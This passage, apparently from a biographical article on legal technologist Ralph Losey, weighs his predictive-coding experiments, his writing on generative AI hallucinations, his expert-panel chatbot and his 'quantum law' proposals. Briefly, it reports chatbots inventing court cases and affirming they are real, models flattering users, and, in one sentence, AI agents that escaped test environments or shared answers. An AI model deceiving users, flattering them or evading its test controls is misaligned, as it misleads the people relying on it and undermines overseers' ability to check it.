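None of these rulings measured how well the search worked. In May 2012, Peck paused MSL's review and production while Carter considered whether to let the plaintiffs amend their complaint and bring a collective action. The case made predictive coding respectable, but evidence that Losey's version works better than others has to come from tests.

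### Two reviews of the Enron emails

Losey ran one such test himself and described it in detail on his blog. He searched 699,082 documents from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, by two methods. One was multimodal, and in the other, which he called monomodal, he relied on predictive coding without the additional searches. He concluded that the multimodal method was better.

Herbert Roitblat, whose research Peck had cited, disagreed in OrcaTec's *Further Adventures in Predictive Coding* (2013) and an earlier post. He praised Losey's account as a great service to the field, but said the results did not support the conclusion. OrcaTec also worked in predictive coding, so Roitblat had a stake in the debate, but anyone can check his calculations.

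The main difficulty was that relevant documents were very rare. Losey estimated that the collection contained 928 relevant documents from his random sample for the multimodal review, and 1,773 from his sample for the monomodal review. Both reviews covered the same collection, so the estimates could not both be right. Losey combined the two samples with a third and settled on 0.18% of the collection, or about 1,260 documents. At that rate, a random sample of 1,500 contains about three relevant documents, and finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by a third.

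Roitblat thought measuring recall directly would require around 400 relevant documents. To find that many at random, Losey would have had to read about 222,000 documents, nearly a third of the collection. Roitblat instead compared elusion, which was 0.094% for the multimodal review and 0.085% for the monomodal one. The method Losey considered worse did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are about half the estimated share of relevant documents in the whole collection, 0.18%. Taken at face value, this means each review missed roughly half of the relevant documents, but the figure is very rough because the samples contained so few relevant documents.

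Cormack, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, argued that a more sensitive test might find a difference. According to Roitblat, Cormack looked only at the relevant documents that only one of the two reviews found. If the methods were equally good, each should have found about half of these. The multimodal review found 56%. Cormack called this a sign test, after a standard method for comparing pairs of measurements.

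Roitblat replied that a sign test needs scores that can be higher or lower, whereas these were yes-or-no decisions. That objection is too strict, because statisticians routinely use a closely related method, McNemar's test, on paired yes-or-no results. His stronger objection was that the documents were not a random sample and did not behave like coin flips. Emails come in threads and near-copies, and a search that finds one often finds the others, so a hundred extra documents may represent only a few separate discoveries.

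Roitblat's most damaging point holds whichever test is used. Losey was the only judge of relevance, and he acknowledged narrowing his idea of it between the two reviews. The multimodal review might have found more documents only because he was counting more of them as relevant. A fairer experiment would have used several reviewers, with a separate person judging all the results by one standard.

### The EDI-Oracle study and TREC

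The Electronic Discovery Institute and the software company Oracle ran a larger comparison in 2013, using documents about Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems. Participants sorted the documents into three categories: responsive (what the other side has asked for), privileged and "hot" (especially important). Losey writes on e-Discovery Team that he won first place as the only one-person team, ahead of vendors and large groups of reviewers. His biography there does not specify which categories his first place covered, and a reviewer could be the best at spotting privileged documents but mediocre at finding responsive ones.

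The study's early release gave only the participants' ranking by F1, without recall or precision, according to *Comment on early EDI* (2013), a blog post by Backstop, one of the participating companies. Readers therefore could not tell how far ahead the winner was. The rules also barred participants from identifying their own entries, so readers could not match Losey to a result. The release showed no correlation between cost and accuracy ranking, which makes it more believable that one careful lawyer could beat an expensive team.

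Losey also led a team in the Total Recall Track of the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, in 2015 and 2016. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, runs TREC so that different groups can try their search methods on the same material. In 2015 the team searched three collections containing 1,657,682 documents in all, and searched each collection for ten topics. These thirty searches were a far broader test than two reviews of the Enron documents. The often-quoted total of 16,576,820 documents for 2015 counts each document ten times, once for each topic.

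The track also had an automated baseline, a program that searched without a lawyer choosing the queries. Because multimodal search takes a lawyer's time, it is worth using only if it beats the baseline, either by finding more of the relevant documents at the same precision or by returning fewer irrelevant ones at the same recall. High recall alone would not show that it beats the baseline, because the program might reach the same recall. Losey's biography says he participated in both years but gives no scores.

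Kroll Ontrack, which handled Jackson Lewis's data and had Losey on its advisory board, supplied the software for his TREC team. The company sold predictive coding to law firms, so it stood to gain from a good result. An outside organiser makes it harder for a vendor to influence the scores, but the vendor can still choose which scores to advertise.

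## Writing on generative AI and quantum law since 2022

Losey had about ten years' experience with predictive coding when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike predictive coding software, generative AI writes new text by predicting likely words. Within weeks of the release, Losey publicly discovered that this text can be false.

By his own count, he has since written more than 150 articles on generative AI and related subjects. They appear on his blog, on the legal publishing site JD Supra and on the website of EDRM, an e-discovery organisation. According to his biography, he also competed in the AI hacking contest at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas in 2023.

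### Two lists of cases

In late December 2022 Losey asked an OpenAI model to choose and describe the five most important e-discovery decisions of the previous year. The model gave citations to Westlaw, a legal database he did not have access to, and he could not find the cases on Lexis, the one he used. He asked for better citations but could not read those cases either. He published the list anyway as *Surprising Top 5 e-Discovery Cases of 2021* (2022), with a warning to double-check it.

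He should have noticed the error in one citation, which places a 2021 decision in the second series of the *Federal Supplement*, a set of court reports, although that series ended in 2014. All five supposed cases are also about criminal investigations, which is odd for a field that deals mainly with civil lawsuits.

He then published a list of cases for 2022, none of which dated from that year. According to eDiscovery Today (2023), he had tidied the wording without reading the cases. A reader named Maura noticed the dates in the citations. She was probably Maura Grossman, whose research Judge Peck had cited in *Da Silva Moore*. Losey took the post down and published an account of the mistake, blaming a recent concussion and his excessive trust in the software. When he repeated the request, he got different cases each time, with nearly identical reasons for their importance. He had believed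 that the version he used covered 2022, but a commenter replied that, according to OpenAI, it did not.

This was several months before a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with invented cases. Losey had made much the same mistake, but on a blog, where it could not harm a client. He corrected the second list quickly and frankly, but EDRM's copy of the first has no correction.

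His next experiment was safer because he knew the subject well enough to catch errors. On 28 January he published *Chat GPT Helps Explains My Active Machine Learning Method of Evidence Retrieval* (2023) and disclosed that ChatGPT had generated over 80% of the text. In the notes for a June webinar on JD Supra (2023), he called the new models "almost" the droids he had been looking for, but complained that they could handle only about 12 pages at a time. He added that his experiments were qualitative, not quantitative, as are most of his later ones.

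### Was his writing in ChatGPT's training data?

Losey writes in his biography on e-Discovery Team that the training data for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, included more than 740,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from his writing. "If confirmed", he adds, this appears to make him the most heavily represented individual legal writer in that data. He calls the discovery a strong motivator to keep writing.

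The figure almost certainly comes from a different dataset, C4, a collection of web text that the Washington Post analysed in 2023. Google made C4 by filtering one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* explains. ComplexDiscovery's *Exploring the Inclusion of eDiscovery-Centric Resources in the Google C4 Dataset* used the Post's search tool to look up 55 websites. It lists 530,000 tokens from Losey's blog and 210,000 from his training site, a total of 740,000.

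Google trained its T5 model on C4, and Meta used the data set for LLaMA. OpenAI does not disclose what it used for ChatGPT, according to The Washington Post's *We're Washington Post reporters who analyzed Google's C4 data set*. Some of Losey's writing may well have reached OpenAI through Common Crawl, which supplied about 570 of the 753 gigabytes of text used to train the earlier GPT-3, according to Thompson (2022), in *What's in my AI*. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that text was his. Isha Marathe of Legaltech News also described C4 as a foundation for OpenAI's models, a common confusion at the time.

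His claim to first place is also unproven. His blog had more tokens than any other individual's blog on ComplexDiscovery's list, but the list covered only e-discovery resources. The counts are for whole websites, so they may include readers' comments and quotations from judges. Institutions supplied far more tokens. In the ranking LawSites (2023) published, Cornell's free legal library was 300th among all websites in C4, while Losey's blog was 29,362nd.

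### How to question a chatbot

A hallucination is false output that a generative AI model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Losey's early advice on reducing these errors was partly technical. In *Creativity and How Anyone Can Adjust ChatGPT's Creativity Settings*, he explained how to lower the model's "temperature". A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely one. This makes the output more predictable, but the most likely words can still be wrong.

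By December 2025 he had decided that the cure for AI hallucinations was "not technical". In *Cross-Examine Your AI*, Losey (2025) blamed them on models' tendency to please the user, on training text in which writers seldom admit ignorance, and on lawyers who ask vague questions and accept polished answers. He compared AI to a consulting expert, who advises a lawyer in private and can safely be wrong. Once the lawyer relies on the output in a brief or a letter to a client, it has to withstand the scrutiny a testifying expert would face.

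His procedure has three phases:

1. The lawyer asks a narrow question, specifies the jurisdiction and date, and supplies the facts.
2. The lawyer asks for the reasoning and authorities behind each step, the weakest assumptions and the best opposing argument, then has the model restructure its answer and looks for contradictions.
3. The lawyer reads every cited case in a trusted database, confirms the quotations and checks the facts against the client's records.

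In one of his examples, a model produces a neat timeline for an employment retaliation case. The lawyer asks which dates are certain, learns that the order of two meetings was a guess, and goes back to the documents.

Losey claims that hallucinations "collapse under even moderate questioning". His evidence is three hypothetical cases of his own, in which the questions always work. But in *Mata*, which he cites, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the invented cases was real, and it answered yes. The third phase is much more dependable because it does not rely on the model's answers, which can also be invented. Other lawyers recommend the same combination. In the ABA Journal, one advised pushing back on the AI, while David Kemp of the law firm Ropes & Gray said that nothing substitutes for reading the cases.

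Courts have often dealt with lawyers who skip that step. Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of decisions about hallucinations in court filings. It had almost 700 entries when Losey wrote in December 2025 and more than 1,300 by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). These totals do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. LexisNexis, which sells its own legal AI, quotes a California judge who nearly put a brief's authorities in an order. The judge had found them persuasive, then looked them up and discovered that they did not exist.

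Losey's procedure would have missed some of these failures because the responsible lawyer did not know there was AI output to question. The Law Gazette reported that an associate at Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, used AI for a court application without the knowledge of the lawyers in charge. The firm apologised and referred itself to the regulator. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a junior lawyer who denied using AI and a supervisor who did not know how to use it. Both lawyers and their firm had violated the duty of competence. A firm therefore needs to check the citations in every filing, whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

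The comparison with a consulting expert is also weak on the point Losey emphasises, the secrecy of the expert's work. Fortune warned that the government can subpoena a defence strategy typed into a chatbot. A lawyer's own prompts have a better claim to protection than a client's, but they may not be private.

In May 2026 Losey paid more attention to how developers train their models. *The Goblin in the Machine* (2026) discusses OpenAI's explanation of why one of its systems kept mentioning goblins, raccoons and pigeons. EDRM's summary of the article attributes both this habit and hallucinations to training incentives. If so, hallucinations are at least partly a technical problem that better training should reduce. Losey still tells lawyers to verify the output.

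Little criticism of his writing about AI has been published, apart from readers' corrections in his first weeks with the technology. In *AIs Debate and Discuss Losey's Last Article* (2025), he had Google's NotebookLM generate a debate about his cross-examination method. The debate may have helped him find weak points, but it can't replace criticism from someone who has tried the method and seen it fail.

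### The Panel of AI Experts for Lawyers

Losey's best-known AI tool, *Panel of AI Experts for Lawyers*, is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with written instructions and reference files without changing the underlying model. His company, Losey AI, released it in June 2024 after what it called a year and a half of development. Much of that time must have gone into earlier prompts, because OpenAI introduced custom GPTs only in November 2023.

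The user describes a problem and chooses panelists from a list of suggested experts. Following Losey's instructions, ChatGPT then writes a debate among them and proposes solutions. For example, a law firm deciding whether associates may use AI for research could choose an ethics specialist, a trial lawyer and a computer scientist. Losey used to call this a "Hive-Mind", according to EDRM's *ChatGPT's Surprising Ability to Split into Multiple Virtual Entities to Debate* (2024). He later concluded that each panel should include a contrarian to counter the model's tendency to agree with the user.

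He tested the tool by running it and publishing the results. The first three articles covered twenty panels, all on AI hallucinations. The fourth, *Omni Version Test of the Panel of AI Experts*, used a newer model, GPT-4o, and covered AI mentors for young lawyers. He suggested that such panels might soon replace human speakers at conferences. Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, told EDRM that the output was not exactly what he would have done but was "a giant step forward".

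These tests show that the tool can produce a readable discussion on at least two subjects. Losey published the results, which let others repeat his work. But he wrote the instructions, chose the topics and judged the answers himself, much as he had been the only judge of relevance in his Enron experiment. In a fairer test, the panel, ordinary ChatGPT and human experts would answer the same questions, and other lawyers would grade the answers without knowing their source.

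The panelists also share one model, so their agreement is weak evidence. If five independent experts each had a 10% chance of getting a question wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five panelists repeat what one model has learned, that chance could be close to 10%. The debate may still raise a point that the user had overlooked.

Losey went further in *Panel of Experts for Everyone About Anything* (2025), introducing a version for the general public as "a better, more reliable way" to get expert advice. His tests did not compare its reliability with that of human experts. He wrote in *Custom GPTs* (2025) that such tools need constant updating, so his results from 2024 may not apply to a later version.

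### People in charge, and for how long

Since his first mistakes with AI, Losey's main position has been that people and AI should work together, with a person in control. His earlier multimodal method applied the same principle to document review.

In December 2025 he put this into a six-part rule called H-Y-B-R-I-D in *2025 Year in Review*. Under the rule, a human stays in charge, gives the AI the steps a program can handle, sets limits, reviews the results and their sources, keeps logs, and discloses the use of AI. He called it "the new standard of care", but cited no court or regulator that had adopted it. His main evidence was a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study in which, he reported, teams of people and AI beat fully autonomous agents by 68.7%. He did not explain there whether that figure measures speed, cost or quality.

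Losey borrowed the term "Sin Eater" from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, for the person who takes the blame when an AI system makes a mistake. He wrote that in legal work this person is the lawyer. He was less definite about whether the law should ever treat AI as a person, as it treats corporations. He thought the urgent problem was how to test AI output that resembles testimony, and he proposed a method for authenticating the system's logs.

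Losey's expectations of more general AI have changed. Between February and May 2025, he wrote seven articles comparing AI models on legal reasoning, mostly with bar exam questions too new to be in their training data. OpenAI's o3 won because it spotted a conflict of interest and a possible fraud that another model had missed. According to e-Discovery Team, some reviewers already considered o3 an artificial general intelligence. That December, Losey judged that AI reasoned like an average lawyer and gave it a C. He wrote that people were "still way smarter" and that AI was moving lawyers up from drafting to editing, not replacing them.

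Four months later, in *Will AI Take My Job* (2026), he wrote that the question of replacement was no longer speculative and called for policies to soften the effect on jobs. Later in 2026, Losey began a three-part series arguing that AI had attained superintelligence in mathematics. The third part covers areas where people still do better. Within a year, he had dropped his claim of general human superiority, at least for mathematics. In his 2025 review, he gives no date for AI that surpasses people more broadly and doesn't explain how people would control it, beyond training themselves to use AI well.

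Losey warns of many dangers from AI, 22 of which he matched to tarot cards. He worries about AI in the hands of dictators, especially China's military. In an article on EDRM, he argued that subtle bias could be more dangerous than hallucinations because people are less likely to notice it. In his 2026 articles on AI agents that escaped their test environment or shared answers, he asks, as a lawyer would, what can be proved from the logs. On regulation, he warns against both unchecked risk and "paralysis by over-regulation", but the review does not specify which rules he would adopt or repeal.

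He was more specific about AI companions in *Loneliness Pandemic*, a 2024 essay in whose title he asks whether such chatbots can be "the cure" for loneliness. The essay discusses a Harvard Business School paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In their experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting online with a person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard mattered more than the chatbot's technical performance. The longest experiment lasted a week, which was too short to show whether chatbots can cure loneliness or whether people become dependent on them. Losey acknowledged the uncertainty about dependence and accepted that companion apps might need regulation if addiction or misuse became a serious problem. He also built his own chatbot, Hey Bot, and predicted that newer bots like it would work better than those in the study, though he admitted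 that nobody had tested them.

### Quantum law

Quantum law is Losey's proposed framework for legal proof and judgment when evidence from AI and quantum computers is probabilistic. He has worked on it mainly since 2025, and it became his principal subject after he retired from practice. In his central example, from *When Evidence Behaves Like Water, Law Cannot Think Like a Mouse* (2026), a lawyer receives a technical report produced with the help of a quantum computer and asks the expert whether a second run would give the same answer. The expert replies, "Not exactly. But the distribution is reliable."

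Losey compares an ordinary computer to a mouse that tries one corridor of a maze after another, and a quantum computer to water spreading through the whole maze. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. The program makes some outcomes more likely than others, and each measurement produces one of them by chance, so the operator runs the program many times and counts the results.

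Suppose one outcome has a 70% probability and the expert runs the program 1,000 times. The most likely count for that outcome is 700, but another 1,000 runs will probably give a slightly different number. About 95% of the time, the count will be between 670 and 730. A repeat count of 712 would support the expert, while 550 would suggest that something had gone wrong. Losey calls exact repetition "identity" and repetition within known error limits "fidelity".

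The other side needs more than the final report to test this. Losey suggests that the parties consider preserving the inputs, calibration logs, number of runs, excluded runs and notes of human decisions. This is the most useful part of his proposal, because an expert who quietly discarded 300 awkward runs could make an unreliable result look stable. The hash values Losey championed in 2007 could show that nobody had altered the saved results, but not that the results were complete or correct.

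### Does it need new law?

Early in 2026, the course outline on e-Discovery Team's *Quantum Law* page argued that law's long-held assumption of a causal, reproducible world was "no longer fully tenable". Courts, however, already handle probabilistic evidence, such as a DNA expert's testimony about how rarely a stranger's profile would match the sample.

Epidemiology is a closer comparison. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people normally develop a disease, but 30 in 10,000 do after exposure to a chemical. If the study is sound, about 20 of those 30 cases, or 67%, are due to the chemical. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and some courts accept a risk that has more than doubled as evidence of this. The court is still deciding what caused the illness, using probability. In his slogan, "From Causation to Probability", Losey treats a way of proving causation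 as a replacement for it.

In *Why Quantum Law, and Why Now*, published in June 2026, Losey cites DNA and epidemiology and concedes that Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, "should work fairly well", though quantum evidence will stretch it. Another rule already covers evidence about a process or system that produces a result, and judges already ask about testing and error rates. In December 2025 he had predicted special "replication hearings" and a new legal standard of truth. Six months later he described the task as applying familiar duties to new facts, which is more convincing.

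In his other example, an expert offers a simulation after a battery fire in an electric car, and it produces a range of outcomes. Losey would ask who chose the inputs, whether anyone excluded runs, and whether another team could reproduce the pattern. Lawyers can ask the same questions about simulations on ordinary computers, many of which also vary from run to run because they use random numbers. A quantum simulation could be harder to check if the opponent had no access to a similar machine, and judges would then have to decide how much access and disclosure was fair, as they did with predictive coding. Both examples are hypothetical, and Losey accepts that today's quantum computers are not ready for ordinary lawsuits.

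Losey's warning about encryption is more urgent, and lawyers can act on it without accepting his theory of evidence. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption now in use, so thieves can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Losey tells lawyers to identify information that must stay secret for years and to ask vendors when they will adopt the National Institute of Standards and Technology's new encryption standards.

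He teaches both subjects in an online course, *Quantum Law: From Causation to Probability*, which he recommends in both 2026 articles. The outline has five classes:

- the basics of quantum computing
- encryption
- evidence and proof
- the combination of AI and quantum computing
- ethics and human judgment

Students work at their own pace. Losey promises "No math", which may attract lawyers, but deciding whether 712 or 550 is close enough to 700 requires some statistics.
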